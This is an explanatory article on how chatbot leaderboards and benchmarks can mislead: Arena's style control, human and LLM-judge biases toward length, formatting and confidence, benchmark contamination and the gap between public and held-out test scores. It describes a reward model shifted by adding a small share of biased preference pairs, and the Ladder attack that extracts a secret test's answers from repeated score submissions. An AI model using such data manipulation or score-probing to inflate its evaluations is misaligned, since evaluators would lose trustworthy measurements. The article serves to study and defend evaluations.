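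Before any adjustment, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The table lists some of the rank changes from September 2025.

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
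| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell furthest when Scale controlled for length. The method was most useful for o3, which Scale ran through OpenAI's API. The API often returned answers without formatting, which probably lost o3 votes. Controlling for formatting alone raised it from ninth to fifth, but this corrected more for how the site received the answers than for the model's ability.

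More surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a wait with careful thought, but accepts that something unmeasured may explain the pattern. One obvious possibility is that slower answers are sometimes better. Claude's "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. Adjusting for loading time removes some of the credit for that reasoning along with any credit for the wait.

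### Llama 4 as a test

Style control should be useful in a case like Llama 4's, where Meta customised one version of Maverick for human preference. On 7 April 2025, The Decoder reported that this version fell from second place to fifth with style control on. That is a small drop, no larger than Grok-3's in the ranking from earlier that month. The Maverick version scored 1417 without style control and 1307 with it, but the 110-point difference doesn't measure the style effect, because the adjustment can shift the whole scale.

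The released Maverick ranked 32nd without style control, so that rank can't be compared directly with the tuned version's fifth place. Their scores without style control can still be compared. In the Hugging Face copy, the model in 32nd place had 1,283 points, so the tuned version probably led the released one by about 135 points. With that lead, the tuned version would win about 68% of battles between the two.

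The four style features can account for only part of this lead. If the tuned version exceeded the released one by a full unit on all four features in every battle, the August 2024 coefficients would explain 56 of the 135 points. Length alone could explain the whole gap only if the tuned version's answers were more than three units longer every time. They would have to be about 28 times as long if one unit is a relative difference of 0.3, as in the earlier example.

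So most of the tuned version's advantage probably came from something that style control does not measure. The tuned version may have had a friendlier tone, since it also lost places when Arena controlled for sentiment. It may have been better at conversation in ways that users would value after the vote, or Meta may have picked a variant that scored well by chance. Readers can't tell from the adjusted rank which of these explanations apply. A model may therefore still rank high under style control because it was tuned for voters.

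The advantage did not disappear soon. In an example that accompanies Arena's ranking code, LMArena fitted the model without style terms to 140,000 battles released in July 2025. The tuned Maverick ranked ninth, 57 points behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gap implies that voters would have preferred Maverick to Gemini about 42% of the time.

### When longer answers are better

The main objection to style control is that a longer answer may win because it is better. It may explain a step or cover a case that the shorter one leaves out. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning on a hard question, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. Similarly, refusals are short and usually lose, but for reasons other than their length.

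Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, here the quality of the content, influences both the length and the vote. The regression data show only that longer answers win more often, so the model counts the whole pattern as an effect of length. Estimating a separate strength for each language model doesn't solve the problem, because the same language model gives fuller answers on some questions than on others.

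Adjusting for length can remove credit for better content. Suppose, as an invented example, that length itself accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.249 coefficient, and that the other 0.149 reflects better content in longer answers. A model whose answers are one unit longer than its rivals', and correspondingly better, should lose 17 points for length but loses 43, so the adjustment has removed 26 points of real quality. The same error helps a model that gives short answers with thin content. Nobody can calculate the true split from the votes alone, because any split that adds up to 0.249 fits them equally well.

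Dubois and colleagues' test of AlpacaEval gives weak evidence that longer answers win partly because they are better. They told the model to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. If the judge had been reacting only to length, and the formula had corrected for it perfectly, the win rate would have stayed at 50%, but it fell to 41.9%. The test doesn't show whether the concise answers had lost something useful or the correction was too weak.

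Another difficulty is that style control is meant to estimate how a model would do at equal length, which depends on answers the model never wrote. If told to write half as much, some models would cut padding and others would cut the explanation, but the formula makes the same adjustment per unit of length for both.

The unadjusted ranking is not necessarily correct either. Leaving length out of the regression assumes that every vote won by a longer answer reflects quality, which is at least as strong an assumption as the opposite one. If length is partly padding and partly substance, a model's fair position lies between its two ranks. If length and formatting were the only traits in question, Claude 3 Opus would belong between 10th and 16th in August 2024, and GPT-4o-mini between 6th and 11th.

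### Traits that the formula leaves out

A style-controlled score still includes everything voters reward besides length and formatting. An answer can still win votes by flattering the user or stating a guess as a fact. Arena publishes its method, so developers know which features it measures and can shift their effort to others.

The adjustment changes how developers can raise their scores. If a developer pads answers by one unit and gains the usual 43 points, the regression removes all 43. Padding raises the adjusted score only where voters like it more than average. Cutting text that voters don't miss also raises it, which is a healthier incentive. The original four features do not cover tone and confidence, so the incentives there are unchanged.

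*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena's votes and conversations from 2024 and 2025 to study what users want. It found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers and answers with a negative tone. Over the same period, models from OpenAI and Google became more assertive, while Anthropic's stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if developers were tuning for voters, but it could also happen if models became more accurate and had less reason to hedge.

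If Arena added a term for assertiveness, as it did for tone, the same problem would return in a worse form. A model that says it is unsure when it doesn't know the answer gives the user true and useful information. Treating all hedging as style would remove the credit for that honesty, along with the penalty for hedging on questions the model should be able to answer. Flattery is hard to count, so Arena would need a language model to recognise it, and that model's mistakes would affect the ranking.

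### Style as part of what users want

Some users want long explanations or a friendly manner, and they have good reason to choose a model that provides them. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because many users still preferred its style, even though GPT-5 was more capable. A ranking that removes the effect of style would not have predicted this demand.

Caoui, of the University of Toronto, treats each Arena vote as a consumer's choice between two products. His statistical model estimates how much users value different features of an answer and lets their tastes vary with the prompt. He then estimates how much better off users became between July 2024 and July 2025 as new models appeared.

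The benefit per user rose by 38% if people pick the best model for each question, and by 54% if they stay with one company. A survey estimated that the average American user got $98 of value a month in 2024, so these increases are worth about $37 to $53 a month. For the average user, 61% of the gain came from more intelligent models, as measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can take in. The other 39% came from tone, readability and formatting.

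| Use | Share of the gain from intelligence | Share from style |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71% | 29% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 32% |
| Practical guidance | 53–56% | 44–47% |

These figures are evidence against treating style as pure noise, especially when people ask for advice, and against using one coefficient for every prompt. In Caoui's estimates, bold text, tables and lists help most when people seek information or practical guidance. Complex language helps in mathematics and coding, but voters dislike it in most requests for guidance. A single coefficient will therefore correct too much in some categories and too little in others. Caoui also disagrees with Scale about speed. He finds that voters like reasoning models less than their benchmark scores would predict, and he attributes this to the wait for a response.

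The study's main weakness, which Arena shares, is that it counts an answer as valuable if the voter chose it, so a confident mistake that wins a vote counts as a benefit. The share it attributes to intelligence also depends on benchmark scores, which developers may have raised without improving their models' ability. The dollar figures and the division between intelligence and style are therefore rough, and the paper is a preliminary draft.

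The adjusted ranking is more useful to a company that plans to feed the answers into its own software or specify their length and layout, because the model's default style matters little to it. For someone choosing a chatbot to talk to, the unadjusted ranking may better reflect the experience. A large gap between a model's two ranks is a warning to both buyers, because it means the model's place depends heavily on how it presents its answers.

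### The trials that Arena planned

LMSYS called style control a first step and acknowledged that the analysis was observational, meaning it used whatever answers the models happened to write. It planned to run randomised trials of length and formatting. If length were assigned at random, longer answers would not tend to have better content, so a difference in votes would measure the effect of length itself. The April 2025 post on sentiment repeated the warning that the data were observational.

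Arena does not appear to have run the trials. The version of the 2024 post on Arena's current site, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), still describes them as a plan. The changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 lists dozens of changes to the site's methods and data, but no randomised trial of style. Arena can run experiments on its visitors. In March 2026, it began converting 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and two months later it used the resulting votes to find and correct new biases.

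## Experiments that change style and hold content fixed

Arena's votes can't show whether longer, better-formatted answers win because of how they look or because they contain more. Liu (2026) tried to separate these explanations in a set of 140,000 battles by looking only at pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, predictions based on which models were competing scored 0.53, while those based on simple text features, such as word count and bold type, scored 0.585. Style therefore still predicted the winner slightly better than chance. But two models that are equal on average seldom answer a particular question equally well, so the answer with the better layout may also have had better content.

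An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the style directly. Researchers take one answer, rewrite it in another style without changing what it says, and ask people or an LLM judge to choose between the two versions. If style doesn't matter, each version should win about half the time.

### What a fair comparison needs

The rewriting must leave the content unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. In 2024, Guiming Chen and others published answers to 142 questions. GPT-4 had rewritten the answers, adding emojis and headings to some and references to others. *VoirDire* (2026), which reuses these answers to study ten LLM judges, warns that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the original answer.

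*RATE* (2024) partly corrects for the unintended changes a language model makes when it rewrites an answer. The model rewrites the answer to add a feature, such as a list, then rewrites the result to remove it. Researchers compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so any incidental tidying affects both versions. Someone still has to judge whether the rewrites kept the content, because there is no reference answer to check them against.

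Raters should also see the versions in random order, without knowing which is which. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed volunteers 30 pairs of answers, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code that produces headings, lists and bold text. One volunteer picked "Response 1" every time. Because the order was random, those choices split into 14 for markdown and 16 for prose. Soumik excluded them, though they would have added only noise and no false preference.

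### Wrong answers against short or clumsy ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested which faults judges penalize most. They had GPT-4 write six types of answer to each of 40 general questions, each at about 100 words and at about 50, which made 12 answers per question. They then revised the answers by hand. One type was correct, three contained factual errors, and two imitated the mistakes of someone learning English.

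Judging every pair in both orders took 5,280 comparisons. The judges were 377 crowd workers, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. Twenty better-educated raters, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, which start at 1000.

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
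| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The major errors were obvious, and one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Even so, based on the crowd's ratings, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, compared with 31% based on the experts' ratings. GPT-4 did mark down major errors, but it rated answers containing them above answers with bad grammar, and it rated answers with several minor errors above short ones.

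The comparison of long and short answers does not isolate style, because GPT-4 wrote the short answers separately and an answer half as long usually contains less. The LLM judges also had instructions to consider the level of detail. The grammar comparison is fairer because the answers were equally long. The experts' ratings are imprecise because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

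In a second round, Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately. The crowd gave short answers with major errors 955 points and short correct answers 963. These workers seem mostly to have missed the errors, rather than noticed them and decided that something else mattered more.

### What LLM judges penalise

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered one model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. In one version, they changed an important fact in every answer by hand. In the others, a language model changed the style, with instructions to keep all the factual claims.

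| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Some of the larger penalties are reasonable. Most readers would dislike the sarcastic answers, which were deliberately obnoxious, and heavy compression can remove a useful explanation while keeping the facts. The 13% penalty is harder to defend, because a wrong key fact can make an answer useless. No people rated the altered answers, so the experiment can't show whether human voters would have been stricter.

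Feuer and colleagues also had four LLM judges score several qualities separately. The style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations are weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also give it a high style score.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) built 200 pairs of answers for each of several features by deleting that feature from existing answers. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.25%, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%.

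The same paper shows how easily this preference can enter training. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which learns from past preferences to predict which answer people will like. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained one after removing every example containing a list from its data, and it chose lists 51% of the time. When they added examples in which the version with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data (about 500 pairs at most), it chose lists 77.5% of the time. For bold text, the same share of examples raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

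A chat model trained with these reward models started using more lists and bold text. Developers who use preference data could therefore unintentionally train a model to format its answers heavily. But real votes are less one-sided than the added examples, so the same number of votes would probably have a smaller effect.

### People and LLM judges compared

Two later studies had people and LLM judges compare the same rewritten pairs. Soumik tested five LLM judges on 50 questions, with each answer written in both markdown and prose, and repeated every comparison with the order reversed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown more often than prose by 76 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68, and GPT-4o by 10. For the human part of the study, Soumik and one volunteer judged the set of 30 pairs.

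*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewriting method to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models and three LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also chose between the versions.

| Feature added | How often models chose it | How often people chose it |
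|---|---|---|
| Markdown (Soumik) | 73–97% for four LLM judges, 53% for GPT-4o | 57% |
| Lists (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 89.5% | About as often as reward models |
| Flattery (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | About 75–85% for LLM judges | About 50% |

Soumik concludes that the LLM judges' preference for markdown is a bias that people don't share, but sixty human verdicts are too few to establish that. The margin of error is about plus or minus 13 points, and the two human judges agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The larger human sample of Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests that people do like structure, at least in the form of lists.

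When two versions of an answer have the same content, raters have little besides formatting to go on, so even a mild preference can settle nearly every choice. A strong preference between the two versions therefore does not show that formatting decides most real battles. In a sample of ordinary preference data, where content also differed, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure.

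The gap between people and LLM judges is clearer for signals that have nothing to do with the answer itself. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added a marker to each answer, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, without changing the answer's text. LLM judges lowered their scores, while three computer science graduates, who rated 250 pairs for each type of marker, changed their ratings by at most 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

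Most of the LLM judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with stronger models. Judges from the same period differed widely in bias, which suggests that benchmark operators should measure the bias of the judge they use.

### Confident answers hide errors

Confidence may do more harm than length and formatting, which are easy to see, because it can affect whether a reader notices a mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the answers, and another marked errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

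The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in confident answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Ratings of confidence and overall quality correlated at 0.68.

The models wrote new answers for each instruction, so the content was not fixed. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own error counts are therefore needed to distinguish a change in the answers from a change in how well people checked them. Independent checkers would have made the evidence stronger. The researchers also left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction.

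### Re-grading real votes

Rewritten answers are artificial, so another way to test voters is to have someone check whether the better answer won in past battles. Surge AI did this with 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

Surge AI published two examples of voters choosing a false answer. In one, the winning answer misstated when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Surge AI says the voter chose the cake pan answer because it looked more confident, but the vote doesn't include a reason.

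The 52% figure is much less informative than the examples. Surge AI did not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who re-graded them, or whether the graders knew which answer had won. If it picked battles that looked suspicious, or counted ties as disagreements, the figure would be too high. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells competing evaluations. For example, it ran blind preference tests for Microsoft AI on 1,276 tasks with its own pool of raters.

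Taken literally, and if every battle had a winner, the figure would mean that voters agreed with Surge AI no more often than chance. That conflicts with earlier data, in which Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between voters and experts. A fair test would draw votes at random and have at least two graders judge each battle without seeing the results. The graders' rate of disagreement with each other would show how much disagreement to expect among careful people.

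Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that even if only 10% of votes come from careless or hostile voters, some models can move by up to five places in the ranking.

### When style deserves the vote

When people prefer the formatted version of the same answer, the experiment shows that formatting affects votes, but not that the voters were wrong. Formatting can make an equally accurate answer clearer and therefore more useful. For example, a list can make steps easier to follow and help readers find the answer faster.

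Some evidence suggests that the benefit is real. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts rewritten by a language model, especially for clarity and excitement, although they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics but showed little or no preference for it in creative writing. A judge that favored formatting regardless of whether it helped the reader would be less selective, and Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to readability on technical questions.

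Style becomes a problem when it outweighs a difference in substance. Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones, and the cake-pan voter chose a plainly false answer. *Search Arena* (2025) ran a regression on votes for models that search the web. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost as high a coefficient, 0.27. Better answers may also have had more citations of both kinds, which would raise both figures. Still, voters who checked the sources should have rewarded the relevant ones far more.

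How far style misleads voters seems to depend on who they are and what they are asking. On *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about scientific literature, users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena, and the effect of length was also weaker. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

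People can also sincerely prefer an answer when they first read it, but not later. Goedecke, a software blogger, argues that people who ask a question just to compare two answers may prefer the more polished one, but choose differently when they need to fix a program. The experiments above don't test this, because participants in all of them judge the answers soon after reading. Researchers could test it by having people complete a task with each answer and measuring how well they do.

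### Which adjustments the experiments support

Formatting has the best experimental support among the features in Arena's formula. People prefer lists even when the content is the same, so the regression is probably removing a real effect of presentation. The case for removing that effect is strongest on benchmarks with LLM judges, some of which favor formatting more than people do.

Length has the largest coefficient in Arena's formula, but the experimental evidence for its effect is weaker. Researchers can double an answer's length without changing its content only by adding padding, and LLM judges disagree about padding. When Soumik added filler, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models tended to prefer the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges differed from people most on padding and vagueness. People may therefore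 reward length partly for the content that comes with it.

Confidence is the most important trait that the formula leaves out. It raises ratings and makes errors harder to spot. When raters miss a false statement, adjusting for length or formatting cannot restore the penalty it should have received. Arena's four original style features also leave out citations, so a model could gain votes on search questions by adding irrelevant sources.

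Flattery may affect Arena's ranking less than is commonly thought. People in the rewriting experiment were about evenly split on whether they preferred it, and Liu found no significant link between a simple measure of flattery and winning. But that experiment used single questions, and flattery could matter more over a long conversation. It is a greater risk where an LLM judge decides the score, because the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly preferred it.

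## Comparing public test scores with held-out test scores

A developer can raise a model's score on a benchmark with an answer key by fitting the model to its questions, even though confidence and neat formatting earn no credit there. To check for this, an evaluator can score the same models on a held-out test set of similar questions that developers cannot see or train on. A model that has the ability its public score implies should do about as well on both. If it does worse on the held-out test, the developer may have over-optimised for the public one, or the held-out questions may be harder.

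### What the gap contains

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap into three parts. In terms of accuracy, their equation is

public score − held-out score = over-optimisation + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance is the easiest part to deal with. With 10,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is at most about one percentage point.

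Differences in difficulty are harder to separate from over-optimisation. The cleanest method is to divide one pool of questions at random before anyone sees them, so that the two halves differ in difficulty only by chance. If the public test already exists, the evaluator has to write new questions and check their difficulty another way, such as by timing people on both sets. Comparing many models also helps, because a harder test should lower all the scores in a regular pattern, while over-optimisation should lower scores most for the models whose developers tuned hardest.

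### ImageNet: lower scores in nearly the same order

Researchers had been comparing image recognition models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 images. They repeated the original procedure, taking photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time as the originals and giving crowd workers the same instructions for matching them to labels.

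Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early neural network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each one-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. If later researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

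Recht and colleagues then tested how much the choice of images matters. They recorded the share of workers who agreed that each photograph matched its label, and built three versions of the test.

| How they chose the images | Average agreement | Change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test's agreement rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Agreement of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
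| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three versions, so a small choice in building a test can move accuracy by 14 points without any over-optimisation. Harder images are therefore a plausible explanation for the drop, but this doesn't show what made them harder. The first version matched the old test most closely on agreement and still had the largest drop. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out that over-optimisation had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

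### Kaggle: a random split

Kaggle usually splits each competition's test at random into a public part and a private part, so the two should be about equally difficult. Contestants submit predictions for the whole test but see only their scores on the public part. Their scores on the private part decide the winner.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and held-out test scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average gap was within two percentage points in either direction, and the gaps centred on zero. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the split was not truly random, and the other four had very little independent test data. One of those four had a public test set of 90 examples, and another drew its roughly 4,000 examples from only seven people.

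Over-optimisation should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions. In one of the four largest competitions, these submissions' public scores were about one point too high. The researchers' statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially near the top, so some over-optimisation probably occurred. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable protection.

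A one-point effect can still decide a close contest. In a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, which had nearly 2,000 participants, the team that led on the public data fell to eighth on the private data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. For this reason, *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, compares them with the private rankings.

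The ImageNet and Kaggle results may not apply to language models. Chen and colleagues, who modelled leaderboards as a game, point out that older benchmarks came with a fixed training set, whereas developers of language models choose their own data. A language model can therefore learn the test questions and answers in training, while ImageNet researchers could learn about the test mainly by scoring models on it repeatedly.

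### GSM1k: new school mathematics problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without AI help to resemble GSM8K, a popular school mathematics benchmark.

Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the public test. The Phi and Mistral model families did worse on the new problems in almost every version and size, but leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same on both tests.

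The new problems in GSM1k don't seem to have been harder than those in GSM8K. When annotators saw one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they picked it out 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

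Zhang and colleagues also found some direct evidence of memorisation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps between their public and held-out scores. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation probably explains only part of the gap.

A model with no gap between its two scores may still have seen the public questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that did equally well on both tests, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for its largest model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the answers. In that case, its public score is accurate despite the contamination. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower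 on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

GSM1k uses new questions in an old format, and no such test can detect training on the test task. Even if a model scores as well on GSM1k as on the public test, part of its score may still come from practice on similar problems.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks reviewed by experts, in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it urged other developers to do the same. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

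At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features that the description did not mention. One task required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared only in the hidden tests, so a correct program with a different function name would fail.

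OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini recalled both when given only a task's identifier. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure had added to their scores.

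Memorization can raise a score more when a test requires a name that the task description doesn't give. A solver working only from the description can't guess the name, but a model that remembers the project's later code may know it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the description did not require, along with the software version that introduced it.

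Later scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0%, according to Morph, a company that sells services for coding agents. At that score, it would have failed only 25 tasks and passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI called extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered details of those projects or inferred what the tests required from the surrounding code. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

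### Public and private code in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe its three parts:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects
- 276 commercial tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups, with published scores
- 858 held-out tasks from another 12 open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps secret.

The open-source projects have licences that require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect these licences to discourage companies from training on the code, though they do not prevent it.

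The table compares runs that appear to have had the same limit of 50 turns per task.

| Model | Public tasks solved | Commercial tasks solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
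| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Different test limits can exaggerate these drops. Morph treats the 34-point gap between Sonnet 4's 9.1% and a public score of 42.7% as a loss on private code, but most of it comes from looser limits on the public test. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard gave the models in its main public ranking up to 250 turns and unlimited spending.

Newer models also do worse on the commercial tasks than on the public ones. Morph copied both of Scale's rankings in September 2026, and the top models in those rankings used the same agent program on both sets. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and 43.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and 47.1%.

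Deng and colleagues at Scale attribute the gap to the difficulty of business code, while Scale's leaderboard page describes the private score as a more realistic measure of how models generalise. Without a random split between the public and private sets, or a difficulty check like GSM1k's, the data can't show which explanation is right. The differences between models are more informative, because a harder test alone should lower similar models' scores by similar amounts. GPT-5.4 lost 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6, but this is weak evidence that any one developer over-optimised, since the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points and these are the two most extreme of the leading models.

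The 858 held-out tasks would allow a much better comparison, because they come from the same kind of project as the public ones. Deng and colleagues set them aside to check for over-optimisation, but Scale says it will not publish the results on its public leaderboards.

### Questions newer than the model

Another approach is to use questions written after the developer collected the training data. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench do this for software tasks. According to *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), their builders use AI agents to collect new issues from software projects and set up the programs needed to test each solution.

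Questions can stay public under this approach, but each one is held out only for models trained before it appeared. Each new model needs a new batch, which may be harder than the last. A falling score could again mean either contamination or harder questions, unless the evaluator also runs older models on the new batch. Collecting tasks automatically also risks repeating the flaws that OpenAI found, because project discussions often omit details that the tests require.

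### How a secret test leaks through its scores

A developer can learn about a secret test without seeing its answers if the evaluator scores enough submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no ability to answer the questions. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. The attacker submits 400 sets of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%, about 200 of them. The attacker then submits, for each question, the most common answer among the kept sets.

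Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, by about 0.6 points on average. Combining 200 of them adds up these small advantages, and the final submission scores about 57%. On any other questions it would still score 50%. In general, the error from this attack grows at least in proportion to

√(k / n)

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden questions. A developer who keeps whatever changes raise the score is doing something similar, though less efficiently.

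### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's solution is to report less. The evaluator chooses a margin and compares each submission with the best score reported so far. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and reports it. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old best score. With a margin of one point, five submissions might go like this:

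| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 71% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 72% |

The developer never learns that the second submission beat the first by 0.4 points, so it can't build on a difference that may be due to luck. The random-guessing attack fails because most guesses give the attacker no new information.

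Blum and Hardt measure the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the reported best score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, this error is very likely to be no more than a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The proof relies on the reported score changing rarely. With a one-point margin, the score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of feedback sequences a developer could receive, and a large enough test is unlikely to give misleading scores in any of them.

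The number of submissions matters much less under this bound. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten, but on a test of 4,000 questions it raises the Ladder's bound by only about 11%. Test size matters more. Halving the bound takes roughly eight times as many questions. For 100 submissions to a 500-task benchmark, the formula gives an error of 28 points, leaving out the unspecified constant, so the guarantee is of little use for a test as small as SWE-bench Verified. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe over-optimisation on small tests.

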